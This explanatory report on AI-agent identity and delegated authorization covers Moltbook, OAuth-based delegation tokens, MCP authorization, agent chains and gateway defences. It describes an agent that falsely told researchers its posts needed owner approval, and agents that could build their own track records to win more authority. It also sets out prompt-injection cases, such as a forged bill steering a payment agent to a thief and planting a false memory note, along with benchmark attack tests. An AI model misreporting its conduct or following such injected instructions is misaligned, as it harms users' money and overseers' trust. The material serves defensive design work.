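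A person could publish on Moltbook by sending the same web request that an agent would send. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Checking owners more carefully would not have changed this, because a verified owner could still type her agent's posts herself. Even if the company that runs the model signed everything the model produced, she could ask the model to repeat her text word for word, and the copy would be signed.

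Li tried to separate the two from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person intervenes whenever it suits them. The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

CoV = *σ* / *μ*

Li classifies accounts by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, treating those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. An account that posts after gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a CoV of 0.18, while one that posts after gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has a CoV of 1.44, although both average four hours. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes that Li traced, including the crustacean religion, began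 with a clearly autonomous account.

This evidence is suggestive about the population but weak about any one account, because a person's script on a timer looks autonomous and an agent that responds to the news looks human. Li found no significant association between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or the profile of its owner, so the main support comes from the 44-hour outage. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li explains that scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to enter new keys. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, attributing a high share of scheduled agents in the days after the restart to their not needing manual reconfiguration.

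In early February, Moltbook responded with a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and keep people out. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for passing it. The agent receives a short arithmetic problem, written in words broken up with stray symbols, and has five minutes to return the answer to two decimal places. Ten failures lead to suspension. A patient person can solve the problem by hand, and anyone can paste it into a chatbot. Browser Use's *Prove you are a robot* describes a harder version for a different service, with the numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language such as Toki Pona. Most people would fail that version unaided but could pass it with a language model.

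Passing such a test shows that a person or program could solve a puzzle at that moment, but it does not show who wrote the accompanying post. The test also appears to have wrongly failed at least one account, eudaemon_0, which Moltbook briefly suspended as a result and later reinstated as verified.

Asking the agent doesn't settle the matter either. One agent told Lai and colleagues that it could not post replies without its owner's approval. The owner said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

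Researchers who study how agents behave among themselves need to know which posts people wrote. The distinction seems to matter less for security. 10a Labs argues that the attacks are equally dangerous whether an agent or a person posts them, which seems right, because a malicious instruction can steal Nora's password whoever typed it. To prevent further attacks, the platform needs to know which account to block and who is responsible for it.

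### After Meta bought the platform

Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr. A Meta statement, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, praised the founders' idea of connecting agents through an "always-on directory", though such a directory is useful only if its entries can be trusted.

Within days, Moltbook issued new terms of service that made users "solely responsible" for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. Digital Today reports that the terms also denied agents any legal rights. One user reported that Moltbook had cancelled every API key again and would issue a new one only after a human verification step. The site was still running late in the year. Lai and colleagues wrote in September that an owner takes charge of an agent by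 claiming it through an X account.

The new terms establish who is to blame, but someone still has to find that person. In August, Lai and colleagues looked up the X accounts behind 1,494 agents that had posted regularly for at least four weeks. X had no live account under 213 of those names (14%), because the owners had renamed or deleted their accounts or X had suspended them. The share is probably higher among accounts created only to post spam for a few hours.

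## Delegation tokens that tie an AI agent to a user

A Moltbook API key worked for anyone who held it and didn't record what the agent's owner had allowed. A better credential for Nora's agent would identify both Nora and the agent, cover only the payments she wants it to make, and expire on a set date. Most current proposals build such a credential from OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people use when they click "Sign in with Google" or let one website read their data on another.

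### How OAuth and OpenID Connect work

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing her password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar is the client, the program requesting access. The airline runs the resource server, which holds the itinerary. An authorization server, which the airline or another company may run, authenticates the traveller and issues the tokens.

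The calendar sends the traveller's browser to the authorization server with a list of requested permissions. She logs in there, so the calendar never receives her password. She then approves or refuses the list. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the calendar with a short-lived code. The calendar exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to each request for her itinerary.

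Each permission on the list is a scope, a short label such as "itinerary:read". Every service defines its own labels. An access token is often a small signed file that contains the issuer's name, an identifier for the user, the scopes, an expiry time and the audience, which is the service that should accept the token. The authorization server signs it with a private key, and the airline checks the signature with the matching public key. The airline can do this without contacting the authorization server, but then it won't know if the traveller has since withdrawn her permission.

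Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST points to an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which also requires the client to prove that it holds a particular private key. Someone who copied the token from a log file could not use it without that key.

An access token grants permission but does not necessarily identify the user to the service. OpenID Connect adds that information with an ID token, a signed record of who signed in, when, and for which website. A service called an OpenID Provider issues the ID token when the user signs in.

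### Three tokens for one electricity bill

South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. They propose using two new tokens alongside the ordinary ID token.

| Token | Main contents | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is, as in an everyday login | The OpenID Provider |
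| Agent-ID token | A unique identifier for the agent, and optionally its abilities, limitations and documentation | Probably the OpenID Provider |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permissions, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and optionally the agent's goal and an address for logs | The user |

The proposal does not state outright who signs the agent-ID token. The OpenID Provider is the natural choice, because the user registers the agent there and services go there for information about the agent.

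Services can use the optional details in an agent-ID token to account for an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video assessment. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

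Suppose Nora wants her household agent to pay her bill this way, and her bank already trusts her OpenID Provider. In January, Nora signs in and the provider issues her ID token. The platform registers the agent with the provider, which issues the agent-ID token. Nora then signs a delegation token that lets the agent pay up to 200 euros at a time, until 31 March, to the account numbers of her electricity company, water company and landlord. The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the token changes.

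In February, the agent reads the 140-euro bill and sends the bank a payment request with all three tokens. The bank checks the signatures and compares the hashes, so nobody can attach Nora's grant to a different agent. It checks the expiry date and queries the revocation address to see whether she has withdrawn the grant. It then applies the intersection rule, pays the bill, and records both Nora and the agent in its log.

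In a working version, the delegation token would need a reference to Nora that stays valid when she signs in again, because ID tokens usually expire within hours and her grant lasts for months. She would also need her own private key, perhaps on her phone. She doesn't need one in ordinary OAuth, where she clicks a button and the authorization server signs the token. Her own signature would be better evidence in a dispute, because neither the platform nor the provider could have forged the grant without her key.

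None of this would expose the forged bill, because the request to pay the thief would arrive with the same three genuine tokens.

### From "pay my household bills" to a scope

Unless asked for a list of account numbers, Nora would probably tell the agent to pay her household bills and ask her about anything unusual. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks, such as paying bills, and limits on resources, such as files, accounts and tools. Resources are easier to control because someone can list them and ordinary software can enforce the list, using a policy language such as XACML or KAoS. Tasks are harder to define, and a language model may interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts.

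They therefore recommend strict rules for resources, with plain-language instructions about tasks as additional guidance. A language model drafts the rules from the user's instructions, and the user corrects and approves the draft. In their example, the user lets an agent read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's directories and denies access to one called "financials2023".

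The user's instruction covered every financial folder, but the draft names only one. If a colleague adds "financials2024" to the project the following year, the agent may be able to read it. Nora's instruction could lose some of its meaning in the same way. Suppose the model turns "household bills" into her three payees and "unusual" into any amount above 200 euros:

| What happens | What Nora would want | What the rule does |
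|---|---|---|
| A cold winter brings a 230-euro electricity bill | The agent pays it | Refuses it |
| The company charges 190 euros for a month when she was away | The agent asks her | Allows it |
| She takes out home insurance | The agent pays the premium | Refuses it |
| The company sends the same bill twice | The agent asks her | Allows both payments |

Her review of the draft is supposed to catch such differences, but South and colleagues concede that people will miss subtle errors and that longer policies are harder to check. The translation is also a new target for prompt injection, because text that misleads the model while it drafts the rules could give the agent more authority than the user intended. Setting permissions in a conversation separate from the agent's ordinary work reduces this risk. South and colleagues leave to later work how reliably models translate instructions into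 rules.

More meaning can be lost when the rule becomes a scope. A label such as "payments:write" can't specify an amount or a payee. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces the label with a structured description. For Nora, this could include a currency, a maximum amount and an account number. The bank still has to support each field, and she can't set a monthly total if its format has no field for one.

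### Four benefits, mostly argued

South and colleagues argue that their tokens would make agents accountable, let users withdraw authority, keep permissions narrow and work with existing login systems, but they don't measure any of these benefits.

Their argument for accountability draws partly on a dispute in which a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer, after the airline denied responsibility. The ruling shows that a company can be liable for its software, but the chatbot's owner was clear without a token. Delegation tokens would help more on a site like Moltbook, where some agents' owners could no longer be traced through X.

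Tokens are hard to revoke. If the bank only checks signatures, a withdrawn token keeps working until it expires, which could be weeks for Nora's grant. If the bank contacts the provider before every payment, revocation is almost immediate, but the provider learns when the agent pays bills, and payments stop if the provider is offline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that South prepared for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, describes revocation as largely unsolved where agents pass authority on to other agents. The Shared Signals Framework, from the same foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, lets one service quickly notify others when a credential is no longer safe.

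In principle, delegation tokens support least privilege because a service that enforces a token's limits cannot allow more than the token permits. Whether users would choose narrow limits is an empirical question. NIST notes that moving to modern authorization systems has not by itself eliminated overly broad access in organisations.

Compatibility with existing systems is the best-supported advantage, since OAuth and OpenID Connect already work on a very large scale. But with these protocols, Nora might have to authorize her agent separately at every service it uses, much as people log in again when they set up a new email program. Her provider could also build up a record of every service the agent visits. South and colleagues discuss the W3C's Verifiable Credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that the holder keeps and can disclose in part. They protect privacy better,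 but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The largest practical trial of OAuth for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting language models to tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches customer records, and an MCP client inside the agent's software calls them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the protocol's development kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

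The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require authentication, since developers mostly ran MCP servers on their own computers. As agents began to reach servers over the internet, a revision in March 2025 introduced OAuth, and one in June 2025 required servers to check that each token was issued for them. The current rules, in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), date from 28 July 2026 and keep authorization optional. They rely on OAuth 2.1, an update that is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

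When a server requires authorization, it refuses the agent's first request and points to a document that names its authorization server. The refusal should also list the scopes the agent needs. The agent's software opens a browser, the user logs in and approves, and the agent receives an access token. The client must name the server the token is for, and other servers must reject that token. If Nora connects her agent to a malicious recipe service, the service cannot reuse the agent's token at her bank. The July revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies it. The Agentic AI Foundation says that a client's credentials also stay tied to the authorization server that issued them.

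An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another permission. Suppose it has a token for reading files and tries to change one. The server refuses and lists the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token:

{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

The client includes the old scopes so the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. But this step only adds scopes, so a token tends to become more powerful during a long session. Limiting its permissions depends on a short expiry time or on someone removing those the agent no longer uses.

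MCP covers only part of what South and colleagues propose. Its rules apply between the agent's software and the MCP server. When that server contacts Salesforce or GitHub for the user, developers often have to devise their own method for that connection, according to the white paper. The client's identifier may show that a request came from Claude Desktop, for example, but not which agent made it.

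Until recently, MCP also encouraged dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself and receive an identifier. The white paper warns that this creates many anonymous clients not linked to an accountable person or company, which was also Moltbook's problem. The July revision keeps dynamic registration only for compatibility with older systems. The preferred identifier is now a web address where the client's developer publishes a description of the program, so a service can at least see who controls the address.

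### Competing drafts and NIST's project

According to the white paper, existing tools work well when one organisation controls the agent, the services it uses and the logins, such as when a company's assistant queries the company's own customer database. They work badly when an agent crosses between organisations or keeps working long after the user has left. Paying Nora's bill involves a platform, a bank and an identity provider that belong to different companies, and her agent does it while she is at work.

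Several drafts address parts of this problem, and most are before the IETF:

| Draft | What it would add |
|---|---|
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | An access token that names both the user and the agent |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for a company's login system to vouch for a user to another service |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Identities for programs that run across several systems |
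| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request that travels with it from service to service |
| Agentic Identity Schema | A way to create and delete agents' accounts as companies do for their staff |

The first of these is the closest rival to the three-token proposal. It would give the bank most of the same information in a single token, which the authorization server would sign instead of Nora. That makes it easier to adopt but gives Nora weaker proof of exactly what she agreed to. Microsoft, Okta and other companies sell their own systems for managing agents' identities. The white paper warns that if these systems don't work together, an agent could need dozens of identities. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that identity systems do not yet provide the fine-grained controls that agents and their users expect.

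According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST's project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later stages may. In its August post, NIST argues that companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions and a fixed audience, so they don't have to wait for new standards. For consumers, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this work as early-stage. NIST's promised sequel to the August post, on the principles of durable agent identity systems, appeared on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

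### How many tool servers require a credential?

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for MCP servers and sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP session. Of 28,715 candidates, 7,973 responded as working servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

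| How the server authenticates clients | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An open server is not necessarily a mistake, because a tool that reports the weather may have nothing to protect. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected search a company's internal customer database, including more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and home addresses.

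Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many could expose private data or let an attacker take over a user's account. This is strong evidence that adopting OAuth does not by itself make a server secure, but weaker evidence about OAuth servers in general, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration and excluded 316 that had strict company access controls. Flaws in dynamic registration were also the most common kind, affecting 96.6% of the 119.

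*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers did not use OAuth in July 2026. Some of these servers may have required an API key, so they were not necessarily open to everyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines open servers with those that used fixed tokens or keys. Differences in the samples probably explain much of the gap between the two figures. Padilla drew on more sources, including software registries, and tested the servers' tools as well as their logins, which is easier on servers that anyone can access.

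Padilla also found 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's computer without any access control. Of the 464 servers in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later. Both surveys cover only MCP tools exposed to the internet, not those that run on a user's own computer or inside a company's private network.

### Approving scopes without reading them

OAuth relies on the user to read the list of scopes and refuse any that seem excessive. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Criminals who have stolen a password already exploit this tendency by sending its owner repeated login prompts until she approves one. People whose agents keep interrupting them may click "allow" just to get on with their work. South and colleagues share this concern, but neither they nor NIST reports how often people approve agents' requests without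 reading them.

Reducing the number of permission prompts usually means requesting more permissions in each one. Under MCP's rules, servers request all the scopes for an operation together so that the user doesn't have to return to the browser several times. In a company, administrators can approve tools for everyone, but Nora has no administrator. According to Descope, a company that sells login software, the July revision was the first to include Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which supports this kind of central approval.

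The white paper suggests that an agent could send a request to the user's phone and do other work while it waits for an answer. The standard for this, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent attach a message explaining what it wants to do. But an agent that has followed the instructions in the forged bill might describe the transfer as a normal electricity payment. Having the bank write the message, using the account number and amount in the payment request, would be safer.

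Requests for approval probably work best when they are rare. South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for routine actions and a prompt for anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. If Nora's three payees are on a standing list, she might see a prompt only for a new payee or an unusually large bill, and she would have time to read it. Prompts can also be misused. NIST notes that elicitation, an MCP function that lets an agent request more information from its user, could be used to ask for her password. The agent could then impersonate her, which delegation is supposed to prevent.

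### When the agent changes but the grant does not

Even if Nora reads every word, she approves the agent as it is on that day. Suppose the platform switches to another company's model in February. The forged bill then leads the agent to save a note in its memory that the electricity company has changed banks. Nora's grant is still valid until 31 March, although the agent using it now has a different model and a false note about where to send the money.

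Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, examine when a grant should survive such changes. They list six overlapping kinds of change that may make a grant out of date:

- changes to the model, instructions or memory;
- new or altered tools;
- the use of other agents;
- a new phase of the task;
- outside text that becomes a lasting influence on the agent;
- weaker enforcement, such as a disabled log.

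A new phase can matter even if the agent stays the same. For example, a coding agent can do far more damage once it moves from testing a program to releasing it.

Their solution is to fix two limits when the user makes the grant. A ceiling, *B*, contains everything the agent could ever do under the grant. A "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive, and any other change suspends it. Nora's envelope might accept a minor update to the model but not a switch to a different company's model. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority at time *t* is

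*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the authority that the system proposes for the agent at that time. Suppose *B* covers the electricity company, the water company and the landlord, but Nora starts with only the electricity company active. After two months without a mistake, the system proposes adding the water company and a roofer. The water company becomes active, but the roofer is outside *B*, so Nora would have to make a new grant.

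Many schemes for gradually trusting agents expand an agent's authority as it builds up a good record. Zhang and Zhang object that the agent often produces that record itself, through its own tests and completed tasks, and so has some control over how much authority it gets. They would let a good record activate authority that the user has already approved, but never raise the ceiling on the agent's authority.

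They prove that no change to the agent can take it past the ceiling if certain conditions hold. Write Eff for what an action actually does and Req for what the monitor, the component that checks the action, understands it to do. Then

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

The proof holds only if the monitor checks every action that matters, identifies everything each action will do, and is beyond the agent's control. It does not show that an action is what the user wants.

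The three-token proposal could detect some changes to the agent. If the platform had to obtain a new agent-ID token whenever it replaced the model, the old hash in Nora's delegation token would no longer match, and the bank would refuse payments until she signed again. The false note in the agent's memory would go undetected because it would not change any of the tokens. Hashing the agent's entire state would reveal it, but Zhang and Zhang point out that this would also reject many harmless changes. For example, an agent that remembers every bill would need Nora's approval again after each one, and she would soon stop reading the requests.

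The bank can enforce the ceiling by itself, because it sees the amount, the payee and the date. It can't see the agent's memory or instructions, so it would have to rely on the platform to report changes outside the envelope. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often agents change in ways that matter, or how often their method would interrupt legitimate work. They propose measuring both by running the same tasks before and after controlled changes. In the meantime, an earlier expiry date limits how long an altered agent can use an old approval, but the user has to renew more often. With a one-month grant instead of a three-month one, Nora would renew twelve times a year instead of four.

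## Passing authority from one agent to another

Nora's grant names only her household agent, but that agent may delegate some of the work. Suppose it uses another company's agent to check each electricity bill against her meter readings, and this bill checker uses a third company's payment agent to send the money. The bank then receives a request from an agent that Nora has never heard of.

According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, at each step in most current systems the next agent either reuses the original token, which gives it more authority than it needs, or has no token, and nobody records its part. If the household agent passes on its own bearer token, the bill checker and the payment agent can both pay up to 200 euros to any of Nora's three payees, including her landlord. Every payment appears in the bank's log as the household agent's, and the bank can't block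 the payment agent without blocking the other two agents.

Access can also spread without any agent passing a token. In one of O'Reilly's examples, a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks another agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent now handles customer records, although no policy gave it access to them. In another example, an agent passes revenue figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside company's drawing service. Each step looks acceptable, but the figures have left the organisation. These are illustrations, not reported incidents. The article's author is developing a token format for chains of agents like these.

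OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the standard that distinguishes delegation from impersonation, allows a token to list the acting parties in a chain, each nested inside the next. But *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't define how authority should shrink at each step, so the bank could see all three agents' names without knowing how much the payment agent may spend.

### A chain with three links

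The usual remedy is attenuation, the rule that an agent may pass on at most the authority it received. It applies the intersection rule again at every link. If *A*ₖ is the authority of the *k*-th agent and *G*ₖ is what the grant to that agent says, then

*A*ₖ = *A*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *G*ₖ

For spending limits, this means that the lowest limit in the chain applies. For expiry dates, it means the earliest. Suppose Nora and her agents make these grants on 1 March:

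| Grant | What it says | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nora to household agent | 200 euros a payment, 500 in total; electricity, water, landlord; until 31 March | The same |
| Household agent to bill checker | 150 euros a payment, 300 in total; electricity, water; until 20 March | The same |
| Bill checker to payment agent | 180 euros a payment, 200 in total; electricity, landlord; until 25 March | 150 euros a payment, 200 in total; electricity only; until 20 March |

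The bill checker tried to pass on a higher limit, an extra payee and five more days, none of which it had, so the bank ignores the excess.

Limits on total spending need more care than limits on single payments. When the payment agent pays the 140-euro bill on 5 March, the bank has to subtract 140 euros from all three totals, leaving 60, 160 and 360 euros. If the bank subtracted each payment only from the paying agent's total, the bill checker could authorize ten payment agents to spend 200 euros each, and they could spend 2,000 euros from a grant of 300.

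Some designers reject strict narrowing. AAuth, a draft protocol from a co-author of OAuth, deliberately lets an agent further down a chain have authority that the agent before it lacked. A server chosen by the user checks whether each step fits the task. This flexibility helps if the payment agent needs to look up an account in a fraud database that neither Nora nor her household agent may search, much as Hardy's compiler needed its own right to write statistics. But the limit then depends on how the server assesses each step, whereas under strict narrowing the bank can check the intersection for itself.

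### Revoking the middle link

On 10 March, the household agent finds that the bill checker has been approving wrong bills and withdraws the bill checker's authority. The household agent keeps its own authority, but the payment agent should lose all of its authority, which came through the bill checker. The next day, the payment agent asks to pay the electricity company 50 euros. This payment is within its limits, so only a check of the earlier grants will reveal that the bill checker's authority was withdrawn.

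If the payment agent obtained its own token through Token Exchange, the bank may go on accepting it until 20 March. Revoking one token in an OAuth chain does not automatically revoke the tokens that depend on it, according to Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a comparison for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. Some newer systems check every link. KYA-OS, for example, looks up a status list for each grant, starting with the first, and treats a list it cannot reach as a revocation. This is safer, but Nora's bills go unpaid whenever one of those lists is offline.

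Revocation depended on a network connection in every system Zagidulin and Caballero examined, because somebody has to report the withdrawal and the service has to learn of it. Short expiry times limit the damage when the service doesn't learn of it. With one-hour grants, the payment agent would lose its authority by 11 March even if nobody told the bank. A withdrawal can also arrive while a payment is under way. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report v0.1 Editor’s Draft*, call this race unavoidable and recommend deciding beforehand whether actions already under way may finish.

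### How Bounded Agents limits a chain

Muruaga, an independent researcher, adds a record of what the agents have already done. A gateway outside the model stands between the agents and their tools. It keeps a signed record of the session, which contains the chain of agents, their permissions and budgets, and every type of action they have taken. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (*X*). At each link, the gateway combines the previous agent's scope with the limits of the new agent's role:

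*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions can only accumulate.

Forbidding certain combinations of actions is meant to prevent harm that isn't apparent from any single permission. An agent that may read confidential documents and send outside email can leak a document. A rule in *X* lets a session include either action but not both. Rules can also cover longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it into a new file and then sending the file to a colleague.

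The gateway allows an action only if it passes six checks:

- the agent has a verified place in the chain;
- the action is within its scope and budget and completes no forbidden combination;
- the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy;
- a person has approved it, if its impact is high;
- the log is available to record it;
- it fits the task that the user declared at the start.

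One of the budgets limits the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1. Muruaga's examples include 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. An agent can reach only resources that score no higher than its ceiling, and by default each link in the chain cuts the ceiling to 70% of the previous one. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1, the next three agents have ceilings of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34. None of the three can reach the customer record, and the last can reach only the calendar entry.

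Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more resources than the agent before it. The proof requires each agent to inherit the amount its predecessor has already used. It covers only a single chain, so it does not by itself prevent two agents with the same employer from each spending what remains. The ten payment agents would still need a shared total.

A second theorem states that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if, for each such outcome, the list *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway must also check actions one at a time, and the list must stay fixed during the session. The theorem nearly restates its assumption, since the difficult part is writing a complete list. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks, Muruaga's complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing, 39.9% of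 those attempts succeeded.

### Testing a fully compromised model

AgentDojo normally tests both whether the model follows injected instructions and whether a defence blocks the resulting actions. Muruaga tests only the defence, by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The experiment uses a version of AgentDojo with 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, up from 629 in the original. The benchmark specifies a harmful call to insert for 609 of the 949 pairs.

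| Attacker's goal | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Delete data or remove users | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Make unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 609 attacks, 18 (3.0%) got past the gateway. The attacker created a calendar event in 12 cases and changed a scheduled payment in two. In these 14 cases, the user's own task called for the same type of action, so the gateway could not distinguish the attacker's action from the user's. In the other four, the attacker deleted a file after the agent had read something, a combination that Muruaga had not put on the list.

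The gateway also blocked legitimate work. Across all 949 pairs, the share in which the agent completed the user's task fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. Even with approvals, completion fell from 68.8% to 58.8% in the banking tasks, while it hardly changed in the travel tasks. A real person would take time to answer and might answer incorrectly.

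The test is strong evidence that a check outside the model can still work when the model has failed completely. It is weaker evidence about delegation, because the benchmark's tasks do not involve a chain of agents. In a comparison that Muruaga ran, Progent, a rule-based system without Muruaga's way of narrowing authority at each link, also stopped every attack, with similar utility. The evidence on chains comes from 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight links. All 99 ended as Muruaga expected, with 23 actions allowed and 76 refused, but these are a developer's tests of their own software.

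Muruaga also wrote separate rules for each AgentDojo setting, so the results reflect well-fitted rules, and rules written by another administrator might do worse. The inserted call came at a fixed point, whereas a real attacker could wait or adapt. An attacker could also read a document in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway's history covers only one session. The gateway doesn't examine the details of each call either. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm rather than data theft still succeeded because they needed only one permitted action. A forged bill with a new account number could succeed the same way unless the rules treated each account as a separate resource.

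### Overlaying Governance and SAGA

Ibrahim and Li keep delegations in a live graph instead of tokens. Nora, her agents and the resources are points in the graph, and each grant is a line between two points. An agent gets access only if a path of valid grants leads to it from a person who has that access. Deleting the household agent's grant to the bill checker therefore cuts off the payment agent at the next check, unless another path reaches it. In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, adding agents raised the median time for a check by 30%, to just under 7 milliseconds, though the mean more than doubled.

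Ibrahim and Li prove that every permitted access has such a path behind it, but their theorem does not require the request to come from the person at the start of the path. If a bill checker worked for both Nora and her neighbour, it could use Nora's authority to pass the check while acting for the neighbour, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The theorem also does not require each agent to have less authority than the one before, so designers have to add that rule for each kind of resource.

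*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) controls which agents may contact each other. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write a contact policy for each. A policy might let any email agent from one company make contact using up to ten one-time keys. The receiving agent exchanges each key for a token that works only for that caller, for a limited time and a limited number of requests. If each token allows ten requests, the caller can make at most 100 before the user has to allow more.

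Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on SAGA, which blocked seven, including the use of another agent's token. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could continue until the token ran out. The extra security added 0.165 seconds to a task that otherwise took about 28 seconds. But a contact policy controls only which agents may contact which others. It could stop a stranger's agent from contacting the payment agent, but it would not specify how much of Nora's money the bill checker may spend. SAGA also depends on the Provider, which Syros and colleagues assume will follow the rules.

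### Should authority or identity travel?

These designs all give each agent an identity. Alan Karp, a long-standing advocate of capabilities, thinks agents should pass the authority itself along the chain. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report v0.1 Editor's Draft*, written by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues and edited by Karp, proposes that services require proof that a request is authorized instead of checking who sent it. That proof is a capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. Because nobody can forge a capability, services can treat holding one as permission.

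Nora would sign a certificate that lets the household agent's cryptographic key authorize certain payments. The household agent would sign a narrower certificate for the bill checker's key, and the bill checker would sign a still narrower one for the payment agent's key. The payment agent would present all three certificates to the bank, which would check the signatures and confirm that each certificate stays within the limits of the one before it. The bank would not need an account for any of the agents, and the agents could extend the chain without contacting a server.

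Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent's identity is very useful. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and the owner of a harmful one can start another. They compare it to the identification number of a car that hits yours, when you want to know who was driving. In their scheme, each party needs to know only the party it dealt with directly. If the payment agent misuses the money, Nora holds the platform responsible, the platform holds the bill checker's company responsible, and that company pursues the payment agent's owner.

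For the same reason, Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* opposes limits on how many times an agent may pass authority on. Both Muruaga and Ibrahim and Li include such limits. Suppose someone is allowed to read and change a database but not to delegate. To run a program they only partly trust, and which only needs to read, they might give it their own credential, which also lets it make changes in their name. Karp would ask people not to delegate and have them explain any exceptions.

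Karp draws on years of advising organisations, not on measurements. A gateway that keeps credentials away from the agents would prevent this kind of sharing, but an agent could still forward a stranger's requests as its own. The stranger would get no more authority than the agent had, but the log would attribute those requests to the agent. A ban on delegation is therefore better at limiting damage than at showing who caused it.

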